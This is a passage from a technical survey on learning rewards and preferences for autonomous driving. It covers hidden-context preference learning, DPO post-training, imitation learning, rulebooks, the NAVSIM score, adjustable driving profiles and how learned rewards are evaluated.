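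In the experiments with people, 24 participants were told before each ranking to favour either soft landings or staying in the air, and the algorithm was not given this instruction. Another 26 worked in pairs on the banana task, with each pair's rankings pooled. For the lander, nine or ten well-chosen questions gave the same accuracy as 15 random ones, or about 35% fewer questions. For the robot arm, the reduction was about 10%.

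These experiments show that the method can find two objectives when an experimenter has put two into the data, but they can't show that drivers have two. The analyst has to choose the number of objectives in advance, and Myers and colleagues suggest trying several. Ranking six videos of merges is also hard work, since sorting six items by comparing pairs can take ten comparisons.

### When the context stays hidden

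Most preference learning pools everybody's answers and fits one utility function. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that this function ranks options by Borda count, which is equivalent to a majority vote when there are only two options.

Suppose drive A merges briskly and drive B waits for a bigger gap. In 55% of judgements, A is better by 1 unit, because it saves a few seconds. In the other 45%, B is better by 20 units, because A frightens the passenger. The average advantage of A is

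0.55 × 1 − 0.45 × 20 = −8.45

but A wins 55% of the comparisons, so Bradley–Terry puts its utility above B's by log(0.55/0.45), or 0.2. A car trained on these answers would merge briskly and frighten nearly half its passengers to save the others a few seconds.

This assumes that everyone reports their preference without error. If people made errors as the Bradley–Terry model describes, those who slightly prefer A would choose it only 73% of the time, while those who strongly prefer B would almost always choose B. A would then win just 40% of comparisons and rank second. But error rates show how strongly people feel only up to a point. Somebody who prefers B by 5 units already chooses it more than 99% of the time, so their choices look much like those of somebody who prefers it by 20.

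Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always rank options correctly by average utility, no matter how many error-free comparisons it has. Ordinary preference learning does rank them correctly when hidden context adds the same kind of independent random variation to every option. Driving probably violates that condition, because almost everyone is content with a smooth drive on an empty road, but people disagree about tight merges.

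Borda count also rewards strategic answers. Suppose 40% of judges prefer going first, then creeping, then yielding, and the other 60% prefer creeping, then going first, then yielding. Creeping wins 80% of its comparisons on average, and going first wins 70%. If the 40% falsely rank creeping below yielding, creeping drops to 60% and going first, still at 70%, ranks highest. Paid raters have little reason to do this, but car owners might if they knew that their feedback trained the whole fleet.

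Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is *distributional preference learning*, which gives each option a range of utilities instead of a single number. In one version, option a has a mean μₐ and a standard deviation σₐ, and

P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training finds the means and spreads that best explain the answers. A large spread means that the option's value depends on something missing from the data.

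They tested this with options numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an option's utility equalled its number. From 0.8 up, a hidden variable made the utility either twice the number or zero, with equal probability. Options 0.7 and 0.9 have average utilities of 0.7 and 0.9, but their Borda counts are about 0.8 and 0.5, which reverses the order. Ordinary preference learning closely matched the Borda counts. The distributional version assigned a wide spread of utilities to options above 0.8, where the hidden variable mattered.

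The method also produces an overall measure, r², the share of variation in utility that the recorded features explain. For raters' comparisons of chatbot answers, r² was 0.89 when they judged only helpfulness, 0.77 when they judged only harmlessness and 0.53 when the two sets of comparisons were mixed. An engineer who saw a similar drop after pooling comparisons from commuters and holidaymakers would have a reason to start recording the purpose of each trip.

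A designer can also rank options by a low percentile of their utility instead of the mean, which penalises options that some people may hate. In the chatbot test, the model ranked a harmful answer higher in 25% of cases with ordinary learning. Scoring answers by their first percentile reduced this to 13%, but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two percentage points.

This method can detect hidden context and be careful about it, but it doesn't recover the missing information. With only drives A and B to compare, the formula gives A the higher mean whatever the spreads are. The method also treats the utilities of two options as independent, so it can learn that people disagree about both going first and yielding but, unlike a mixture, can't learn that those who like one dislike the other.

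The problem is worse when groups supply unequal amounts of data. Lin and Brown proved that once one group supplies a large enough share, the learned utility reproduces that group's ranking exactly. With three options, a share above two thirds is always enough. They also proved that if the shared penalty for an unsafe action is so large that everyone ranks every unsafe drive below every safe one, a single learned utility also ranks them that way, given enough data. For drives of 60 steps in which personal taste contributes at most 4 points per step, any penalty above 480 is large enough.

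Lin and Brown trained a reward on data from simulated judges, with one group supplying ten times as much as the others. The reward scored safe behaviour above unsafe, but favoured the majority's target speed or direction. If drivers resemble these judges, a pooled reward could be trusted to discourage crashes, but not to determine whether a car should go first or yield.

### Separate questions and stated reasons

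When someone picks the better of two drives, their choice doesn't show how they weighed speed against safety. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, asked people about the two separately. People watched pairs of simulator clips in which a car crossed an intersection or made a U-turn. In one session they chose the clip that did the task better, in another they marked each clip as safe or unsafe, and in a third they gave an overall preference.

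PreSa trains a policy directly from the first two kinds of answer. It makes the preferred clips more likely while requiring that safe or unsafe classifications based on the policy's own scores match the human labels with at least a chosen average probability. Raising that threshold makes the policy more cautious, so the designer sets the trade-off explicitly.

Human evaluators, who didn't know which method had produced each drive, judged 85% of PreSa's drives safe on average, compared with 77% for a policy trained on overall preferences. They also rated PreSa higher for completing the task. The evaluation used ten trajectories per method across three training runs, so the difference is only a few drives. An older method that also uses separate questions, but first learns separate models of reward and cost, reached only 63%, so how a method uses the answers apparently matters at least as much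 as how the designer words the questions.

People can also explain their choices. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, collected 350 comparisons between clips of a simulated off-road robot avoiding obstacles, each tagged with reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". Their network learned to predict both the choice and the tags. They also tried *regularisation*, which penalises rewards that are very large or that jump from one moment to the next, because a choice between whole clips doesn't show which moments were good.

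Three people then compared the resulting drives without knowing which policy had produced each one. The table shows the share of comparisons each policy won, for two weights of the learned reward relative to the task reward.

| What the reward learned from | Lower setting | Higher setting |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 33% | 23% |
| Choices and reasons | 65% | 67% |
| Choices, with regularisation | 68% | 82% |
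| Choices and reasons, with regularisation | 67% | 80% |

Collecting reasons along with choices helped a great deal compared with choices alone, but regularisation helped at least as much without requiring explanations, and adding reasons to it brought no further gain in these ratings. Reasons might be more useful where judges disagree. A judge who prefers going first and ticks "saves time" reveals more about the hidden context than the choice alone does. Nayak and colleagues didn't test this, since they pooled all the answers into one reward.

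### Thirty drivers and their profiles

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) set out in *Drive My Way* to give each person a car that suits them. Thirty people filled in a questionnaire about their background, driving history and usual trips, then used a steering wheel and pedals to drive 20 scenarios in CARLA, including merging, overtaking, intersections and pedestrian crossings.

The system turns each questionnaire into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that summarises the driver. A second network turns stretches of recorded driving into lists of the same length. Training makes the two lists more similar when they come from the same driver and less similar when they come from different drivers, so the questionnaire comes to predict the driving. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned a driving model that takes the embedding as an input, rewarding it for actions close to those of the driver the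 embedding describes.

They trained the model on 25 drivers and held out five. To test it, they grouped all the drivers into clusters by their past driving and checked whether the drives it produced for each person fell in that person's cluster. They report results for four people, with 12 test routes each. The model's drives fell in the right cluster on 92% of routes for two drivers from the training set, and on 83% for two drivers it was not trained on. An earlier method, which adjusts a car's weights on speed and comfort, did so on 25% to 58% of routes. Ten evaluators rated the similarity between each person's driving and the model's at about 8 out of 10, compared with 3.5 to 6.2 for the earlier method.

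This is good evidence that a questionnaire and some recordings can reproduce a recognisable driving style. It is weaker evidence about preferences, because the person's own driving was taken as their preference, and nobody compared two drives and said which they would rather ride in.

The system also responds to requests such as "I'm in a rush". For each request and scenario, a large language model proposes weights on safety, efficiency and comfort, along with limits on quantities such as acceleration, and experts revise them. On Bench2Drive, the car averaged 7.7 metres per second after aggressive instructions and 6.2 after conservative ones. With fixed weights, the averages were 7.9 and 7.8.

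Combining the two parts separates lasting differences between people from differences between occasions. When merging, the car drove at 9.3 metres per second for the first driver and 6.4 for the second. An instruction to drive conservatively lowered these speeds to 8.8 and 5.8, so the first driver's car was still much faster with the instruction than the second driver's was without it. Real drivers may vary in the same way, but here the shift between occasions came from how the language model and the experts defined caution, not from observing these drivers when they were being cautious.

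### Preferences that nobody expressed

Many end-to-end driving models now learn by imitation first and from preferences afterwards. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* names *direct preference optimisation* (DPO) as the representative method for the second stage. DPO skips the reward model. It takes Bradley–Terry and replaces the utility of a trajectory with

β × log(new probability of the trajectory / its probability before this stage)

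Training raises the probability of the preferred trajectory relative to that of the rejected one. If β is 1 and the model has doubled the preferred trajectory's probability and halved the rejected one's, their ratio has grown fourfold, and the formula gives the recorded preference a probability of 4/5. A smaller β lets the model move further from its starting point before the training updates become small.

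According to the survey, these methods differ mainly in where their pairs come from, and the pairs often don't come from people. *DriveDPO* (2025) has the model propose several trajectories, scores them, and treats the highest scorer as preferred and the lowest as rejected. The score combines closeness to human driving with rule-based safety checks. *Autoregressive End-to-End Planning with Time-Invariant Spatial Alignment and Multi-Objective Policy Refinement* (2025) samples 128 trajectories per scene and takes the five with the best overall scores as winners. For each safety measure, it then picks a loser that does badly on that measure but acceptably on the others, so each pair targets one measure. These pairs can improve a car's driving, but their only information about people is what the designers put into the scores.

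In *VL-DPO* (Xu, Jerfel and colleagues, 2026), the judge is a *vision-language model*, which takes both images and text as input. It receives camera images, the car's speed and route, and a map with 12 candidate trajectories. It then analyzes the hazards in the scene and picks one trajectory. Pairing the chosen trajectory with each of the others gives 11 comparisons. On *WOD-E2E*, the driving model trained on these comparisons scored 11.9% higher than it had before this stage, on a measure based on expert ratings. It also beat a model fine-tuned to imitate the trajectories that people had rated highest. The judge's choices therefore match the experts' ratings often enough to be useful.

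The judge still has to name one winner per scene. If going first and yielding are equally good and the judge picks yielding, going first is labelled as worse in the training pairs. Over many scenes, a slight bias in the judge could remove a manoeuvre that half of all passengers would have chosen. Rating each trajectory separately, as in *WOD-E2E*, avoids this.

Takeovers, when a human driver takes control from the car, come closer to a real preference. *TakeAD* (2025) pairs the expert's action after a takeover with what the current model would do in the same situation, and treats the expert's action as the preferred one. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) allows that the human's driving may also have been imperfect. It treats the car's driving in the six seconds before a takeover as something to avoid, rather than forming pairs. Both use real human judgements at the moments that matter most.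 But whether a person takes over also depends on how nervous they are and how much they trust the car, which is again hidden context, and a drive without takeovers may only have been tolerable rather than good.

Where people do label pairs, there may be very few annotators. *DriveCritic* collects cases in which rule-based scores and human judgement often differ, such as when a driver holds back for good reason and loses points for slow progress. It describes its annotator as a domain expert with more than five years of research experience, and uses verified labels for testing but automatic ones for training. Relying on one expert makes the labels more consistent, but it also removes the disagreement between annotators that could have shown that people want different things.

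## Driving without a single learned reward: imitation, rules and adjustable weights

An engineer who distrusts learned rewards can try to do without them by having the car copy human drivers, follow a ranked list of rules, or use weights that someone else sets while it drives. Engineers use all three methods, often in the same car. The methods differ in who decides what good driving is and in how visible that decision is.

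### Copying what drivers do

*Behavioural cloning* trains a policy to predict the action a human took in each recorded state, usually by maximising the average of log π(a | s) over the recording. This is ordinary supervised learning, so it needs no simulator and no theory of why the driver acted.

The training loss still determines which errors count. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* gives the example of two trajectories that stray equally far from the expert's, one smooth and the other full of needless braking and acceleration. A loss based on distance scores them equally, although passengers would prefer the smooth one.

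Cloning can also average drivers who did different things, which puts the car on the lane line when some stayed in their lane and others changed lanes. Many current planners prevent this with *anchors*, a fixed set of typical trajectories. *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gets its anchors by clustering recorded trajectories. A network then adjusts every anchor to the scene and scores the results. Training is winner-takes-all, so each recorded drive corrects only the trajectory that best matches it.

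Suppose the ramp has two anchors, which end 3 metres and 0.5 metres to the side after three seconds. A training example in which the driver moved across a full lane, 3.5 metres, shifts the first anchor outwards and leaves the second unchanged. An example in which the driver stayed on the ramp shifts the second towards zero. With enough data, the anchors settle at 3.5 and 0 metres, so neither leaves the car straddling the lane line.

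The car still has to choose one. Chen and colleagues' planner picks the trajectory with the highest value of

R = ω₁ log(similarity to human driving) + ω₂ log(no collision) + ω₃ log(stays on road) + ω₄ log(progress, safety margin and comfort)

where the designers set the four ω's. The two manoeuvres stay separate until the last step, when a reward function decides between them.

Later training can also favour whichever manoeuvre the recorded driver chose. Chen and colleagues draw their examples of desirable and undesirable driving only from the quarter of candidates closest to the human's path. If the human went first, a candidate that yielded would probably fall outside this quarter and never serve as a desirable example, even if yielding was also a good choice. However, another part of the training scores every candidate.

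### Errors that build up

A cloned policy learns from states that human drivers reached, but on the road it must handle states that its own actions lead to. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues, 2020) explains that this mismatch, called *covariate shift*, makes the car's errors grow as it drives.

Suppose a car has a 1% chance each second of making a mistake that puts it in a situation unlike any in the recordings, and that it drives badly from then on. In a ten-second test, it will drive badly for about half a second on average. In a one-minute test, the average will be about 15 seconds, which is 28 times as much bad driving in a test six times as long. If the car instead recovered within a second of each mistake, the average would be 0.1 seconds in the ten-second test and 0.6 seconds in the one-minute test.

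One remedy is to let the policy drive during training and have a teacher supply the right action in the states it reaches. The teacher must know what to do in situations that good drivers avoid.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues used a different remedy, *generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL), on the NGSIM recordings of US Highway 101. One network drives in a simulator, while a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish its driving from the human recordings. The first network receives a reward whenever the discriminator classifies its driving as human. The two networks train in alternation, ideally until the discriminator can do no better than guess.

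GAIL therefore uses a reward, but the reward keeps changing during training. If the imitation became perfect, every action would earn the same reward, and an engineer would have nothing useful to reuse on another road. GAIL is derived from maximum-entropy IRL and is trained to match how often people take each action in each state. On a ramp where half the drivers always go first and half always yield, a single policy can match those frequencies by choosing at random each time, even though no driver does that.

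Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe two extensions that address these gaps. The first gives the policy an extra input for driving style and trains it so that an observer could infer the style from the driving. A simulated driver can then stay cautious from one merge to the next. But the styles may reflect anything that varies between recordings, including traffic, so they don't necessarily correspond to objectives. The second extension adds hand-written terms to the discriminator's reward, because specific knowledge about driving is hard to add to plain GAIL.

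### A simple reward for rare dangers

Recorded driving contains little information about crashes. According to *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), even the risky interactions in standard datasets almost always end safely. The researchers gave two existing video-prediction models dashcam footage from just before real accidents, and the models often predicted no collision.

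Researchers at Waymo had tackled a related problem four years earlier. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained policies on more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. Their method maximises

expected return + λ × average log π(a | s) over the human data

so the policy tries to earn reward and imitate people at the same time. They kept the reward simple on purpose. One term is

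min(distance to the nearest vehicle − 1, 0)

in metres, which gives −0.6 at a distance of 40 centimetres and zero at any distance above a metre. A similar term penalises getting too close to the edge of the road. Going first, creeping and yielding can all score zero on both terms, in which case imitation decides between them.

The next table shows results for policies trained on the hardest tenth of the data. A segment counts as a failure if the vehicle collides or leaves the road at any point, and progress is the distance covered compared with the human driver.

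| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% of segments | Failures, all segments | Progress, all segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Adversarial imitation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and reward | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest segments, the combined method failed 38% less often than adversarial imitation, the best of the alternatives. Across all segments, adversarial imitation failed slightly less often, though the gap was small enough to be noise. Adversarial imitation also made more progress.

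The combined method's weaknesses match what its reward left out. The reward had no term for progress, and the car covered 12% less distance than the human drivers. In further tests, Lu and colleagues found that adding a small progress reward closed much of that gap with little loss of safety, while a large one made the driving worse. The reward also had no term for lanes. In a sample of 40 failures from each method, seven of the combined method's failures came from entering another lane badly, and none of adversarial imitation's did. In another 15 of the combined method's failures, the car was hit by one that was replaying its recorded path and couldn't react, so the simulator may have made the method look worse than it was.

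Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the balance between imitation and reward heuristically. The λ in their formula sets how far the car may depart from human habits for a given gain in clearance.

Engineers now train many driving models by imitation first and refine them afterwards. They need a standard for the refinement, and many use written rules or a benchmark's score.

### Ranking rules without pricing them

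*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a system of rules that the self-driving company nuTonomy used in its cars. Each rule measures how badly a drive violates a requirement, with zero meaning full compliance. For a speed limit, the violation might be the time spent above it. For harm to people, it might be the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies, so that slowing down reduces the violation even when the car can't avoid a collision.

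A *rulebook* ranks these rules without weighting them. Drive x is at least as good as drive y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that y violates more than x does. When the rules form a single sequence from most to least important, the highest-ranked rule on which the two drives differ determines which is better.

In one example, a car comes up behind an obstacle and has four possible paths.

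| Path | Blocked by obstacle | Crosses lane line | Passes too close | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: carry straight on | Yes | No | Yes | Shortest |
| b: squeeze past within the lane | No | No | Yes | Second shortest |
| c: swing out | No | Yes | No | Second longest |
| d: swing out further | No | Yes | No | Longest |

If getting past the obstacle ranks highest and path length lowest, with no ranking between staying in lane and leaving enough clearance, then path a is worse than all the others and c is better than d, but b can't be compared with c or d. Path b is best if staying in lane ranks above clearance, and c is best if clearance ranks higher. Censi and colleagues got the corresponding results when they ran their planner with each order for a test car passing a stationary vehicle.

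Leaving some pairs unranked fits what is known about how people judge driving. A rulebook could rank every collision below every safe merge but leave going first and yielding unranked relative to each other. The planner still needs to pick a path, so Censi and colleagues have developers settle the remaining ambiguities until the order is complete. At the ramp, a developer would then choose between going first and yielding, a choice that had deliberately been left open in the rulebook.

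Strict ranking also has odd consequences, because any improvement on a higher rule outweighs any loss on a lower one. Suppose clearance ranks above progress, the required clearance is 1.5 metres, and a car could pass a parked van leaving a gap of 1.45 metres. The car would wait as long as necessary for the extra five centimetres. Lowering the requirement to 1.4 metres would let it go immediately. The threshold therefore partly determines the trade-off between clearance and progress, as a weight would, and somebody has to choose it. Censi and colleagues suggest learning such thresholds from local driving data.

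Weights can also reappear between rules of equal rank. In another example, Censi and colleagues merged a penalty for changing lanes near an intersection with a penalty for turning sharply:

combined violation = lane-change penalty + c × turning penalty

The path that their planner chose depended on c.

Rulebooks also have difficulty with risk, because they rank outcomes and a car has to act before it knows the outcome. If the top rule were to minimise the *probability* of a collision, and no lower rule could outweigh it, the car would stay parked, since any driving carries some risk. Designers therefore have to decide how small a risk the car may ignore, which is much the same as setting a crash penalty.

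Censi and colleagues also tested a case with no safe option. Two vehicles suddenly appear about 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second, one in its own lane and one in the opposite lane. With braking limited to 3.5 metres per second squared, the car needs almost 13 metres to stop. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to slow down before the impact. When the rulebook ranked avoiding at-fault collisions above avoiding other collisions, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way. The second rulebook thus led to a faster impact to avoid an at-fault collision, even though it gave fault no numerical weight.

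NuTonomy's production rulebooks had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that fully covering the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against frightening farm animals, in roughly a dozen priority groups. They thought human safety belonged at the top but considered the order of the other groups open to debate.

### The NAVSIM score

NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded traffic, combines strict requirements with weights. The planner proposes a path for the next four seconds, and the benchmark computes

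score = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12

NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0.5 if it hits a static object and 0 if it causes any other collision. DAC is 1 if the car stays on the drivable area and 0 if it doesn't. EP measures the car's progress relative to that of a reference planner. TTC drops from 1 to 0 if the car is ever too few seconds from hitting something at its current speed and heading. C measures comfort.

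According to *NAVSIM* (2024), the "PDM score" is named after the Predictive Driver Model, a rule-based planner that used this scoring function to choose among its own candidate paths. That planner's objective later became a standard for judging other planners.

Knox and colleagues pointed out that no weighted sum can require a car to arrive *and* hit nothing. Multiplying by NC and DAC solves this problem because a serious collision makes the score for that scene zero, however much progress the car makes. But unlike a rulebook, the score doesn't distinguish a serious collision from a slightly less serious one.

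The part in brackets sets explicit trade-offs. Losing all the comfort points lowers the score by 2/12, as much as losing 40% of the progress. Maximising the *average* score also implies a trade-off between progress and crashes. A path with 80% progress and full marks otherwise scores 11/12. A path with full progress scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it ends in a serious crash, so a learner would accept a crash risk of up to 1/12, or about 8%, to gain the last fifth of the progress. A car that stood still with a full safety margin and full comfort would score 7/12, the same average as a planner that drove perfectly in seven scenes out of twelve and crashed in the other five. The crash trade-off matters little when the score is used to compare planners that rarely crash, but an engineer who uses the score as a reward adopts all of these trade-offs.

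The benchmark also covers only part of what happens in a merge. *S2Planner* (2026) points out that the other cars follow their recorded paths whatever the planner does, and that the planner cannot revise its proposal. A driver who would have slowed down to let the car in won't do so in this test, so going first looks more dangerous than it would be.

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a later version that uses traffic that reacts and ignores a penalty if the human driver in the recording broke the same rule. This avoids penalising a car for crossing a line to get round an obstacle, but it lets one recorded driver determine when a rule may be broken.

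The weights changed too. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) lists the new weights as 5 for progress, 5 for time to collision, and 2 each for lane keeping and two kinds of comfort. Progress therefore fell from 42% of the weighted part to 31%, while comfort rose from 17% to 25%. A planner trained on the new score would optimize a different objective from one trained on the old score.

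Researchers now often use the score to train planners as well as to test them. *FlowR2A* (2026) does both, and *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) trains its planner to predict the separate component scores. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* uses a reward of the same form to choose between futures generated by a video model. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* says that such rewards are easy to compute and reproduce, but often fail to capture whether a lane change is natural or a yield is well timed. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) examines whether the score remains a valid measure once planners are trained on it.

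### Whether the exact weights matter

*Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that these weights don't need to be exact. Its planner scores candidate paths on progress (weighted 0.9), comfort (weighted 0.15) and distance from other cars, with a penalty of 1.5 for a collision. On a set of difficult city scenarios, changing the weights had only a minor effect on the benchmark score, but removing a whole term lowered it noticeably, especially when that term was progress. Removing the collision terms hurt performance more in a separate set of crowded lane changes, where the car had to deal with other drivers more often.

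The merge table helps explain why. Suppose the weights on progress and gap always add up to 4, and jerk keeps its weight of −1. Going first is best when the weight on progress is above 2.67, and yielding is best when it is below 1.67. Raising that weight from 2.6 to 2.7 makes the car go first instead of creeping, but raising it from 3 to 3.9 changes nothing. The weights affect the choice only when the best paths have similar scores, and in many traffic situations one path is clearly better than the rest. If a term is missing, the planner may choose the wrong path even in these easy cases.

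The result has limits. Distelzweig and colleagues kept the weights within what they considered reasonable ratios, and never gave comfort more weight than progress. They also measured the effect on an overall benchmark score, which can be similar for two cars that handle a merge differently, so passengers might notice a difference even when the score is stable. And the planner chose from 128 ready-made candidates that already stayed within the road's edges, followed its direction and kept to the speed limit, so the choice of weights could do little serious harm.

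The choice of reward probably matters more in reinforcement learning, because a learner can search for unusual behaviour that earns a high reward. In Lu and colleagues' tests, for example, the size of the progress reward mattered.

In Distelzweig and colleagues' planner, the assumption about who adapts to whom mattered more than the weights on goals such as comfort. The planner predicts several possible paths for each car, then goes through the cars in turn, making the paths that fit best with everyone else's more likely. When it updated its own car first, the other cars tended to adapt to it, but when it updated its own car last, it adapted to them and performance dropped significantly. The planner also counted progress and comfort only for its own car, so the other drivers' rewards covered only keeping clear of others.

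### One policy for many weights

A designer can leave the weights unset. In *multi-objective reinforcement learning*, the reward at each step is a list of numbers, such as progress, gap and jerk, instead of a single number. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every item and better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates form the *Pareto front*. All three options in the merge table are on it, since going first makes the most progress, yielding leaves the most room, and creeping leaves more room than going first and makes more progress than yielding.

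A single network can cover many trade-offs if the designer gives it the reward weights as an input, alongside the state. Each training episode uses a new random set of weights, and the network learns to maximize reward under whichever set it receives. After training, someone can choose the weights and change them at any time without retraining the network.

A passenger who uses such a dial to give progress and gap equal weight, expecting a moderate style, would instead get the car that straddles the lane line. The designer could prevent this by ranking a rule against blocking two lanes above anything the dial controls.

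A dial can also skip compromises that people would like. Ignoring jerk and creeping, going first gets 5 points for progress and 1 for gap, while yielding gets 2 and 4. If the car can also slow down a little and merge into a later gap, that option gets 3.4 and 2.4, and neither of the others beats it on both measures. With both weights at 2, going first and yielding each score 12 and the later merge scores 11.6. At every other setting, either going first or yielding beats it by more, so no setting of the dial selects it. A rule that required at least 2 points for gap and then maximised progress would select it.

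The best-known driving system with adjustable weights is Gigaflow, which Marco Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple presented in 2025. It learned through *self-play*, in which copies of one policy control all the cars in a simulator. The cars received different reward weights, so the policy learned to drive in many styles and to share the road with cars driving in any of them. It trained on 1.6 billion simulated kilometres without human driving data. *TerraZero* (2026) calls it the most comprehensive demonstration of self-play for driving, but notes that it used only synthetic maps.

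In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies in a similar way on a detailed map of a real city. Changing the reward weights produced the intended variety of driving behaviour. But the policies performed worse than Gigaflow on two benchmarks, partly because they exploited a flaw in the reward at traffic lights and had no incentive to stop at stop signs. If no term rewards stopping, adjusting the weights won't make the car stop, even at the most cautious setting.

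The variety of driving styles comes from the range of weights that the designers sampled, so it doesn't show that human drivers have several objectives. The same network would have learned these styles even if all human drivers had identical aims. To make the simulated traffic realistic, the designers would need to know how weights are distributed among real drivers, which inverse reinforcement learning tries to find out.

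Self-play can also produce habits that no human shares. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained only to maximise reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. It reintroduces imitation by adding a reward for driving that is likely under a model of human behaviour. In *DriveZero* (2026), training a policy by self-play, alongside up to ten copies of itself, gave no consistent advantage over training it as the only learner on the road.

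### Driving profiles on sale

Car makers already sell a coarser version of the dial. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steers, accelerates and brakes while a human watches the road, lets the driver choose a profile. By late 2025, these ran from Sloth through Chill, Standard and Hurry to Mad Max. According to Tesla's release notes, Mad Max would drive faster and change lanes more often than Hurry. Such descriptions don't show whether a profile changes the weights of a reward, selects a style a network has learned, or just raises a speed limit in the software.

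Regulators have removed one option that such profiles offered. An earlier version had a profile called Assertive, in which Tesla said the car might perform rolling stops. Under certain conditions, if it detected no other road users nearby, the car could pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles per hour without stopping. In January 2022, after discussions with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Tesla recalled about 54,000 vehicles and disabled the feature with a software update. Tesla said it knew of no crashes or injuries from the feature.

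Many human drivers roll through stop signs at empty intersections, so a car trained by imitation would learn to do the same. A passenger in a hurry might prefer it, and a reward with a small penalty for breaking traffic law would allow it whenever the time saved outweighed the penalty. The recall overrode all three by making a full stop a requirement that no profile could trade away, like the top rule in a rulebook.

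Speed has been less clear-cut. When Mad Max appeared in October 2025, users posted videos of cars exceeding the speed limit, and NHTSA said it was in contact with Tesla to gather information. Earlier that month, the agency had opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that cars using the system had broken traffic laws, such as by running red lights.

### Who should set the weights

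Only the passenger knows that a train leaves in ten minutes or that a child is asleep in the back, and can easily tell the car by choosing a driving profile. But that choice also affects other drivers. Suppose going first saves the passenger five seconds and delays the driver in the next lane by eight. A car that counts only its passenger's time will go first. It will yield if each second of the other driver's time counts for more than 62.5% of a second of its passenger's. The passenger has little reason to choose a weight that high, and the other driver can't change the setting.

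Manufacturers can see how each profile performs across a fleet, and they may face lawsuits or recalls when one goes wrong. That gives them reason to avoid crashes, but less reason to avoid small delays and frights for other people, who aren't their customers.

Censi and colleagues, who worked for a manufacturer, argued that national and global regulations, rather than engineers, should set the rules and priorities that concern safety and liability, after public debate. Each company would make the remaining choices. This is a sensible division, since a regulator can represent the interests of other drivers but can't know which passengers are in a hurry. Companies could also let passengers choose between manoeuvres that the rules permit.

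The division is easier to enforce with a few fixed profiles than with continuously adjustable weights. A regulator can test five profiles separately, but a policy that accepts any combination of weights might drive well at every tested setting and badly somewhere in between. The maker could narrow the range of weights, but would then ignore some harmless preferences.

For now, regulators can also rely on the person in the driver's seat. In response to questions about Mad Max, NHTSA said that the human behind the wheel remained fully responsible for driving and obeying traffic law. A driverless taxi has no such person, so if a passenger could select the fastest profile, the operator would be responsible for how the car drove.

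## Judging a learned reward when the true one is unknown

Whether a regulator, a manufacturer or a learning algorithm supplies a car's reward, somebody has to check it. For artificial problems, the usual test is *expected value difference* (EVD), the amount of true return that a car loses by optimising the learned reward instead of the true one:

EVD = V(π\*, R\*) − V(π̂, R\*)

R\* is the true reward, π\* is the best policy for it, π̂ is the best policy for the learned reward, and V(π, R) is the expected return of policy π under reward R. Arora and Doshi's inverse learning error is similar but uses the demonstrator's policy instead of π\*.

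Suppose a merging driver's true weights on progress, gap and jerk are 3, 1 and −1, so going first is worth 14, creeping 13 and yielding 9. If the learned reward swaps the first two weights, the car yields and the EVD is 5. If the learned weights are 2, 2 and −1, the car creeps and the EVD is 1. If they are 200, 1 and −1, the car goes first and the EVD is 0, although one weight is far too high. *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends EVD partly because it avoids directly comparing reward functions, which may have quite different forms.

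In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (2015), Jin, Damianou and colleagues could calculate EVD for a simulated highway because the simulation's reward was known. Under that reward, the car had to go as fast as possible, but no faster than twice the speed of traffic when a police car was within two car lengths.

Nobody can calculate this formula for real driving, because R\* appears in both terms and is also needed to find π\*. An analyst could use recorded drivers in place of π\*, but would still need R\* to score their drives. Using the learned reward in place of R\* makes both terms equal, so every learned reward gets a perfect score of zero. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (2021) also uses a measure called EPIC, which compares two reward functions without training a policy and ignores differences that never change the best policy.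 But EPIC can measure the error in a learned reward only by comparing it with the true one.

An analyst can sometimes calculate the most reward that a wrong choice could lose. Going first and creeping differ by 1 unit of progress and 2 of gap. If the true reward depends only on progress, gap and jerk, with each weight between −1 and 1, choosing the worse action loses at most 3 points. This limit no longer holds if the driver also cares about blocking two lanes.

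### Training a policy on the learned reward

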